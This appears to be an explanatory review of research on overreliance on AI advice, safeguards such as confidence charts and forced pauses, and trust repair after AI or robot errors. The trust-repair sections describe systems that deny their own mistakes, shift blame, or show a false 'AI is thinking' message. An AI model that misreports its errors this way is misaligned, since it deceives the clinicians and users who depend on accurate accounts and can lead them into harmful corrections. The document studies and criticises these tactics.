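Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing. The evaluator picks real cases where the AI's output is good, mediocre or poor, and has the intended users judge them with and without the AI. The evaluator then reports the results separately for each level of AI performance. The table shows a hypothetical result for an assistant that will advise on 10,000 patients.

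| AI output | Patients | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,000 | 75% | 92% | +1,360 |
| Mediocre | 1,500 | 75% | 74% | −15 |
| Poor | 500 | 85% | 40% | −225 |
| All | 10,000 | 75.5% | 86.7% | +1,120 |

The average rises by 11 percentage points, and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the assistant. But the assistant would do more harm than good if a wrong decision on the 500 patients with poor output were more than about six times as harmful as one on the other patients (1,345 ÷ 225). That is possible if the AI tends to fail on unusual and dangerous cases. The designer can also see from the separate results what to fix.

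Testing the AI without users would miss the fall from 85 to 40 per cent. According to AI Frontiers, every system the researchers tested had looked impressive in isolation, but testing users and AI together revealed significant vulnerabilities every time. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes, so a hospital still needs to run joint tests even if it chooses its users carefully. The researchers also warn against only patching the failures that tests reveal, because no test finds every failure and patches can add new ones. They prefer to help users recognise failures that nobody predicted.

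Joint tests are slow and expensive, and designing them takes expertise. Most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers are working on software and simpler analyses so that developers can run such tests on early prototypes.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends that developers of safety-critical AI demonstrate that operators can detect its failures and take over "within the time available". The demonstration should account for operators who are distracted or whose attention has lapsed after the automation has worked reliably for a long time.

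### Training and explanations

Training users about AI does not make them immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

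Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, so some of the others may never have seen the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed set was worse than no advice.

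Explanations of the AI's reasoning can increase clinicians' trust but also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations, according to a review of 45 studies summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026). Whether explanations help users catch wrong advice may depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A mark on an X-ray that shows where the AI sees a fracture may therefore help, but a page of reasoning about a drug dose that the doctor could calculate in a minute probably would not.

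### Showing how certain the AI is

Another approach is to show the AI's confidence, so that users know which advice to check. HFES recommends this for all safety-critical AI. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the pill-checking experiment that also measured pharmacists' trust. Thirty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without. The AI showed half of them only whether each feature of the pills matched, while the other half also saw a chart of its certainty. The AI measured its certainty by analysing each photograph 50 times with random parts of its neural network switched off and seeing whether the results agreed.

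The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

| Situation (number of bottles per pharmacist) | No AI | Advice without chart | Advice with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rightly rejects it (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly approves it (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI rightly approves it (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly rejects it (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

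Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected patients against advice to approve the wrong drug. But they base this on only 30 decisions in each group, with 25 correct in the group that had the chart and 23 in the group that didn't.

There is more evidence about false alarms. The chart reduced the harm they caused but did not eliminate it. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, pharmacists with the chart agreed with it 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for pharmacists who had the AI but no chart. Pharmacists with no AI rejected 5.4 per cent of correct fills.

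Pharmacists who saw the chart also rejected more of the correct fills that the AI had approved, 5.9 per cent compared with 0.8 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that the chart introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. Caution cannot fully explain the result, because these pharmacists were also less likely to reject a correct fill when the AI wrongly advised it.

The chart led each pharmacist to catch about one more wrong drug and reject about two more correct fills over the 100 bottles. That is a good trade-off, but the experiment used far more wrong drugs and AI errors than would occur in a pharmacy. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles hold the wrong drug, the AI is right 98.5 per cent of the time, and pharmacists respond as they did in the trial. Pharmacists using the chart would then catch six or seven more wrong drugs and needlessly reject about 490 more correct fills,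 or 75 for each extra wrong drug caught. A pharmacy might accept that if each rejection means a quick second look, but not if each one delays a patient's medicine by a day.

Pharmacists with the chart took about 5 to 8 seconds per decision and those without it took 5 to 9, so an extra display does not necessarily slow people down. However, the group with the chart was about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison with no AI is even weaker, because the checks without AI used different images.

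A confidence display is useful only to the extent that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If the AI is certain and wrong, the display discourages users from checking the advice that most needs it.

### Making users think before they accept

Some systems make users pause, or make their own judgement first, to discourage them from accepting advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. People seldom analyse each recommendation, and often follow a rule of thumb such as "this system is usually right". Delaying the AI's advice gives users time to form their own view, which they can then compare with the advice.

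Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time and gave reasons for the replacement it suggested. In one forcing design, participants had to answer before they saw the advice. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to request it. In the ordinary designs, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately, and one version added a note when the AI's confidence was low.

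| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but participants who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't support choosing a long wait over a required first answer. The note about the AI's confidence did no better than the explanation alone.

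The gain came at the price of good advice refused. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people rely less on correct predictions. The averages allow a rough estimate of how much this cost. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, accuracy on those meals must have been about:

ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

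forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. On these figures, it produces more correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5 ÷ 24 = 0.21). With an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, forcing would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 decisions and cause about 48. It would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least about five times as much harm as refusing good advice. The 5-point loss is imprecise, but the calculation shows why a forced pause on every piece of advice is better suited to a less accurate AI.

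Users also found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, users who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey could choose the less safe version. Forcing helped everyone spot the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at the full task of finding the best replacement.

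These results come from people paid to judge photographs of food and may not carry over to experts. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### Adjusting the assistant to the user's trust

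Pauses take less time overall if the assistant imposes them only on users likely to accept bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* tested this idea with laypeople who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

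Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI respond differently at the two extremes of trust.

When trust was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer. Participants then ignored correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often, depending on the task and the AI, and their final decisions became 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which could account for part of the improvement.

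When trust was above 8, the assistant gave a counter-explanation, which kept its answer but added one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For example, it might diagnose laryngitis but note that the site of the pain could also suggest tonsillitis. Participants accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 per cent less often, and accuracy improved by 8 to 20 per cent. Overall results were best when the assistant used counter-explanations at high trust and the other kind of explanation at low trust.

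Timing the explanations to the user's trust worked better than always showing them. The doctors were less accurate overall when they always saw explanations supporting the AI's advice. Always showing counter-explanations, which argue against the advice, helped less than showing them occasionally. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation.

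The researchers tried two delays, but only with laypeople. A ten-second pause after the advice appeared, imposed when trust was high, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second message that "the AI is thinking", shown before the advice when trust was low, had neither effect. The message was also false, because the AI did no extra reasoning. If it had worked, it would have raised reliance by deceiving users about the quality of the advice.

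Explanations adjusted to the user's trust also helped with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Laypeople whose trust was very low or very high were 67.8 per cent accurate with the adjustments and 58.4 per cent accurate without them.

The method is hard to use in practice because it depends on users to rate their trust in the assistant, and a ward doctor will not do this after every case. The researchers also tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction itself, such as from the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' own ratings, and none of the methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Estimates based on accuracy would also be delayed on a ward, where a doctor may wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

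High trust can also be appropriate. If an assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, a user who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated, and most of the counter-explanations would cast doubt on correct advice. A better trigger would be the difference between the user's trust and the assistant's reliability in that particular case.

### A warning with almost no visible effect

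In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that responds, during use, to the difference between the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. It scores each from 0 to 1 and subtracts trustworthiness from trust. In one session on a legal task, trust was 0.876 and trustworthiness was 0.730. The gap of 0.146 exceeded the threshold of 0.06, so the chatbot classed the user as overtrusting and displayed a fixed warning to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. For undertrust, it displayed a message that the system generally performs well.

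Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer inserted flaws into some answers and chose when to add a correction or an explanation. Without either, the fixed warning had almost no visible effect. When it appeared alone in response to overtrust, the user's trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

One possible reason is that users learned to ignore the messages, as nurses do with frequent alerts. A message was due whenever the gap exceeded the threshold, which happened on 103 of the 144 steps (about 72 per cent). This was partly because the researchers set the system's starting trustworthiness score at 0.925, its language model's result on a general knowledge test. As a result, the chatbot classed all 15 users as undertrusting before they had asked it anything.

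Corrections looked far more effective than explanations that only added context. When the user was overtrusting, corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the system's score on all six occasions, while explanations did so on one of four. But a correction automatically raised the system's score, which narrows the gap even if the user learns nothing. On three of the six occasions, the user's trust also rose.

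The user's score mostly measured reliance, since about 85 per cent of its weight came from whether the person accepted the answer. Someone who read the warning, checked the answer and then accepted it would count as unaffected. Ding and colleagues make no causal claim, because the observer chose the interventions instead of assigning them at random. Still, a designer should not count a permanent "please verify" notice as a safeguard until a test shows that it makes users verify more.

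### How much time each remedy needs

A safeguard against wrong advice has to leave users time to act while the advice is still useful. If it makes them pause before acting, they can decide during the pause, so the response takes as long as the pause or the decision, whichever is longer, plus the time to act. Suppose an anaesthetist has 12 seconds to respond to a falling oxygen level, and needs 6 seconds to decide and 5 to act. Without a pause, the response takes 11 seconds, which is just in time. With a ten-second pause, it takes 15 seconds, so even a correct decision is carried out 3 seconds too late.

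The times in the table come from the experiments, except those for the counter-explanation and the fixed warning, which are estimates. None of these experiments put users under severe time pressure, so the right-hand column is a judgement about where to begin testing.

| Remedy | Time it takes | Shortest window worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | A second or two to read | A few seconds, but with little sign of benefit |
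| Chart of the AI's certainty | 5 to 8 seconds for the whole decision | About 10 seconds |
| Pause when trust is high | 10 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Supporting explanation when trust is low | At least 15 seconds | About 30 seconds |
| Counter-explanation when trust is high | About 25 seconds to read 100 words | About 40 seconds |
| Wait before the advice appears | 30 seconds | About a minute |
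| Required first judgement | As long as an unaided decision, plus time to reconsider | Usually several minutes |

None of these remedies is likely to work when the user has only two seconds to act. A pilot about to hit the ground has no time to read a chart or weigh an explanation. Designers can still train users to recognise a failure and respond with one practised movement. If a joint test shows that users cannot do this in time, the system itself has to provide the protection, through a well-chosen threshold and strict limits on what it may do.

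## Restoring trust after an error

Some errors will get past every safeguard, and each can lower users' trust in the assistant. In the pharmacy experiment, one false alarm lowered trust by about 16 points out of 100 when the advice came first. Trust repair is anything done after an error to restore trust. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) counts any rise in trust after the error as repair, and a return to the earlier level as complete repair. But the earlier level may have been too high. If doctors believed an assistant was right 99 per cent of the time when the true figure was 90, complete repair would restore their overtrust.

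Words, renewed reliable performance or a visible safeguard can restore trust. Suppose a dosing assistant reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the correct dose. A nurse catches the mistake and now doubts the assistant.

The assistant could respond to an error with a message to the user. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, links four kinds of message to different mechanisms. An apology expresses regret and encourages forgiveness. An explanation ("the system misread the unit") tells the user the cause. A promise ("it won't happen again") encourages the user to forget the past and look ahead. A denial ("the record gave the wrong weight") shifts the blame, and Esterwood says it works by misinforming the user, because it usually relies on inaccurate information. The messages are meant to improve the user's view of the assistant's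 ability, integrity (honesty and adherence to principles) or benevolence (concern for the user's interests).

Reliable performance after an error gives the nurse new evidence that the fault has gone, but this evidence is weaker than it looks if the fault is rare. If the fault affects only records that give the patient's weight in pounds, and one record in 200 does, 500 correct doses in a row include only two or three tests of whether it has gone.

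A visible safeguard can limit the harm if the fault returns. A second program could hold any dose outside the normal range for the child's age, so relying on the assistant would be less risky for the nurse. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes contracts and third-party certification as similarly reducing the risk people perceive.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

In a 2025 meta-analysis, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 studies of robots' attempts to repair trust, with 3,763 participants in total. They compared each kind of repair message with no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant but so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

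A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 24 points on a 100-point scale, a message with a small effect would restore about 5 points, leaving about 11 points of a 16-point loss like the pharmacists'.

Some individual studies report larger recoveries. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on simulated construction tasks. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44 per cent of their lost trust during a delivery task and 38 per cent during an information-gathering task. If trust had fallen from 80 to 50, a 44 per cent recovery would bring it to about 63.

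The robot's standard response to failure included the apology, so the study cannot show how much of the recovery would have happened without it. The gain also came mostly from ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partially. This partial recovery is sensible because an apology is not evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Other messages can raise trust without giving users a reason to trust the AI more. Chen and colleagues showed 512 people in China a written conversation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. Trust recovered more when the AI blamed its own retrieval of inaccurate information than when it blamed the user for supplying too little. Trust also recovered more when the AI offered emotional support, including a promise to be "always" there for the user, and when it had a human-like appearance,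 although neither makes its next answer more accurate.

An explanation is more useful if it tells users where the assistant is likely to fail. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* recommends explaining a system's limits after an error instead of giving a generic acknowledgement. The dosing assistant could warn that it may misread weights imported from clinics that use pounds. The nurse would then have reason to trust it less for those children and as much as before for the others. The nurse's answer to a single question about overall trust might show little repair, even though that trust had become better calibrated.

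Compensation may restore trust better than any of these messages. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found it the most effective repair in an online experiment with a robot that repeatedly failed its partner. A hospital assistant has no obvious way to compensate a nurse, but it could search recent orders for the same unit error, which would also protect patients.

### Repeated errors

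Verbal attempts to repair trust become less effective when errors continue. In a simulated warehouse, Esterwood and Robert asked people to load ten boxes with a robot that sometimes fetched a box with the wrong serial number. Each wrong box delayed the team and put its score at risk. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part, and after three mistakes no apology, explanation, promise or denial fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Esterwood adds that this was true of both the robot's perceived ability and its perceived integrity, and that denials were consistently the least effective.

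Lower ratings of the robot's ability were probably correct. It had fetched three wrong boxes during a ten-box task, so participants who returned to their original confidence would have overtrusted it. Lower ratings of its integrity were less justified, because fetching the wrong box is not dishonest. But a robot that promises to improve and then repeats the mistake has broken a promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. An assistant should therefore promise an improvement only after its developers have fixed the fault and tested the fix.

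The warehouse study measured trustworthiness only once, so it cannot show whether the messages worked after the first mistake and then stopped working. In a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake, Esterwood found that the messages made a significant difference only after the second mistake. The reason is unclear, but the result gives reason to doubt that the first apology always works best.

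### Errors and deliberate choices

Users also care why the harm occurred. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) simulated a military mission in which a robot or a virtual human led the participant and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

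The explanation that blamed an error restored perceptions of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the one that described a choice restored only perceptions of ability. Participants responded similarly to robots and humans.

The distinction matters for any assistant with a warning threshold. Suppose a hospital has raised its threshold to keep nurses from switching the system off, and a patient whose risk falls just below it then bleeds without a warning. The software detected the risk, but the hospital had chosen to accept such misses, and an honest explanation would have to include that choice. A supplier could probably win back more trust by falsely calling the event a detection failure. Telling staff about the trade-off before they start using the system might soften their reaction, although the experiment did not test this.

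### When denial works

The temptation to mislead users is strongest when a system denies its error. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) gave participants 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital. For each one, participants either let a robot deliver on its own, which succeeded 75 per cent of the time, or steered it themselves. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake."

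The researchers used the choices of 16 participants to estimate how often trust moved between a high and a low state.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

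Denial was the best message for keeping high trust but never restored trust that was already low. This may explain part of the conflict with the warehouse study, where denial did worst after several mistakes. Users who still trust the robot may believe that something else went wrong, but they have less reason to after seeing it fail repeatedly. The estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Every failure also came with a message, so it is unclear whether denial works better than saying nothing.

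The trust that denial preserved was also expensive. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and gained 30 when they delivered by hand. The average value of sending the robot was therefore:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Delivering by hand earned 17.5 points more on average than sending the robot. Sending the robot would have earned more delivery points only if it succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time (130 ÷ 150). The points don't reflect the effort of steering by hand, but a message that kept people sending this robot generally lowered their scores.

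Mangalindan and colleagues advise against a denial that hides the robot's fault, but accept one that is true. A false denial can also cause further harm. If the dosing assistant wrongly attributes its error to the patient's record, the nurse may change a correct weight, and the unit error will remain for the next child. A hospital could allow the assistant to attribute an error to an outside cause only when its logs show that cause.

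### Recovery through reliable performance

In the delivery study, one successful robot delivery was about twice as likely to restore low trust as the best message (21 per cent compared with 10). F-16 pilots' trust in automatic recovery was also based partly on reports of lives saved. Success can restore trust only if people keep using the system. Participants with low trust sent the robot about half the time, and their trust never recovered when they delivered by hand.

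For these participants, each delivery had about an 8 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21) of restoring trust by succeeding, which implies an average wait of about 13 deliveries. A long explanation after each failure would cut the wait to about 11. In this model, someone who stopped using the robot altogether would never regain trust, however reliable the robot became.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked the recovery of trust more closely in a driving simulator. The 40 drivers could watch videos on a tablet while an automated system steered the car and kept its speed on a motorway, but they remained responsible for safety. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the start for half of the drivers and near the end for the rest. Drivers rated their trust eight times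 during the drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. The researchers traced recovery in the 20 drivers with early failures. These drivers' trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it returned to its original level during the drive without an apology or explanation. The study shows that timing made little difference to the loss of trust, but it provides much less evidence on whether timing affects recovery, because the late failures left less than three minutes of driving.

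This result fits poorly with claims that trust is lost for good. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, states that one major failure can cause "permanent trust collapse", and Esterwood warned after the warehouse study that robots may lose trust irrecoverably. But that study tested whether words repaired trust during a short task. It did not follow people through a long period of reliable performance, so it could not show that their trust would never return. The drivers did experience a period of reliable performance, though it lasted only about ten minutes.

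Still, a simulator leaves out much of what might make a loss of trust permanent. The swerves could not kill or injure anyone or have other lasting consequences. The drivers were taking part in an experiment and had little reason to abandon the system for good, whereas a frightened car owner may never switch it on again. The researchers had also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so the drivers may have judged it less harshly than they would a system in their own car. With 20 drivers, the study could also have missed a small lasting loss.

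The drivers' renewed trust may not have been warranted either. The car had swerved twice in about five minutes, and nobody said the fault had gone. After ten minutes without a failure, the true rate could still have been as high as one every three or four minutes (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ 10 per minute). Yet the drivers soon went back to watching the road about as little as they had at the start. If the car had swerved again, many of them could have been looking at the tablet.

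A designer can rebuild trust through performance more carefully by limiting the system until it passes a relevant test. After the unit error, for example, the dosing assistant could run silently on several hundred past records with weights in pounds. Staff could then see how it handles such cases without waiting for them to turn up among thousands of ordinary doses.

### A second checker

A safeguard can act before the system has built up a new track record. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested whether people lose less trust in an expert when they see an AI correct the expert's mistake. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor at first overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book, an AI found it when the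 advisor asked for a check, or an AI flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

The table shows how willing participants were to use the advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who checked the schedule | No error | Error, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
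| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

Errors significantly reduced trust in the advisor and willingness to return. The loss appeared smaller with AI checking, especially automatic checking, but the three losses did not differ significantly. About a third of the apparent benefit of automatic checking comes from its lower rating when nothing went wrong (5.93 compared with 6.36). Each group had only 22 to 29 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

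Catching the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI. Participants had little basis for judging it, because it was always right and showed neither its reasoning nor its confidence. The researchers suggest that a visible correction shows people both that the process can recover from errors and that the advisor needed help. If so, a hospital that shows patients how an AI corrected their doctor may make care safer but reduce their trust in the doctor.

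The experiment is only indirect evidence about a safeguard on an AI assistant, because a person made the mistake and the AI did the checking. People might react differently if an AI made the mistake and a pharmacist or a second program caught it. Even the group without AI saw a correction, so the study compared ways of correcting an error and had no group in which the error went uncorrected.

How much trust a second checker deserves depends on how independent it is of the system it checks. Suppose the dosing assistant recommends 50 wrong doses per 1,000 and a second program catches 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. If half of the errors come from patient weights that both programs misread, the second program misses all 25 of those and catches 20 of the other 25, so 30 get through. Users would see the same "double-checked" label in both cases, although three times as many errors get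 through in the second.

### Testing whether restored trust is warranted

An experiment would have to show both that the safeguard restored trust and that this trust was justified. Clinicians could judge a series of simulated cases with a dosing assistant that makes a serious error partway through. After the error, the researchers would randomly assign them to continue with no safeguard, a working second checker, or a dummy that displays the same label but checks nothing. The clinicians would rate their trust before the error, just after it, and again after further cases. The dummy would be acceptable only in a simulation, and the researchers would have to tell participants about it afterwards.

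The later cases should include correct advice, wrong advice the checker can catch, and wrong advice it misses. The results in the table are hypothetical.

| | No safeguard | Dummy checker | Working checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Trust just after the error | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Trust at the end | 62 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct advice followed | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong doses that reach the patient | 30% | 45% | 12% |

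In this example, trust rises by 15 points with the working checker and by 7 without any safeguard, so the safeguard accounts for only 8 points. The comparison needs a group without a safeguard because the driving study suggests that much of the recovery may happen anyway. The working checker reduces harm, and clinicians make better use of correct advice. But the dummy checker restores just as much trust while letting more wrong doses through. Clinicians are therefore responding to the label, and would trust the system just as much if the checker stopped working.

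In a better result, trust would rise with the working checker and fall again with the dummy as clinicians learned about the errors the dummy had let through. Clinicians would also keep checking the kinds of advice that the safeguard does not cover. Ratings alone could not reliably show either pattern, so the experiment has to record what clinicians do with each recommendation.

A study would need about 140 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference in final trust ratings. This assumes a standard deviation of 24 points, close to that in the advising study after an error. Using each person's earlier ratings as a baseline would reduce the number needed.

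Existing studies each contain some of these elements.

| Study | Trust before and after the error | Group without the remedy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | Yes | No remedy tested | Attention to the road |
| Naderi and colleagues | Yes | No | Choice to use the robot again |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Stated intention only |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Yes, after every delivery | No | Choice to send the robot |
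| Kim and colleagues (course advice) | After only | Partly, because the advisor corrected the error | Stated intention only |

Only the course-advice study tested a visible safeguard. It could come much closer to a decisive test if it added a rating before the error, a group in which nobody corrects the error, a checker that sometimes fails, and further decisions in which participants can accept or reject advice.

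## Judging the safeguards in live use

Most experiments on safeguards are short and use invented or past cases. A hospital also has to find out whether a safeguard works over months of ordinary use, with slow networks, tired staff and patients who can be harmed. Researchers have closely followed one assistant, AI Consult, through that stage. It is a safety net built on a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from vast amounts of text. It checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship.

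### When AI Consult interrupts

The first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months, but clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Confident clinicians can be wrong, so in January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks visits automatically.

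*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. A check starts when the clinician types in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and then moves to another field. The record system sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the notes so far, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

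| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert. Any change triggers another check.

A yellow alert can still lead to an important diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

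Penda had to correct several kinds of mistimed intervention. It first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Other checks came too early. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert while typing, the software treated this as leaving the field, checked the unfinished notes and produced another red alert. Early versions also showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, until Penda introduced the green tick.

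AI Consult has no numerical threshold. Penda controls how readily the tool interrupts by changing the instructions and examples given to the model. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but Penda made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history after these set off too many alerts. Without a probability for each alert, a designer cannot apply the cost rule directly and has to use a sample of past alerts to estimate how often each colour is right.

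### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups in a quality-improvement study. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

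In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. The study's figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent of visits with the tool, compared with 35 per cent without it, and still found treatment errors in about 49 per cent of visits with the tool, compared with 57 per cent without it.

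The reviewers saw only the visit notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller records rather than better care. Two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered.

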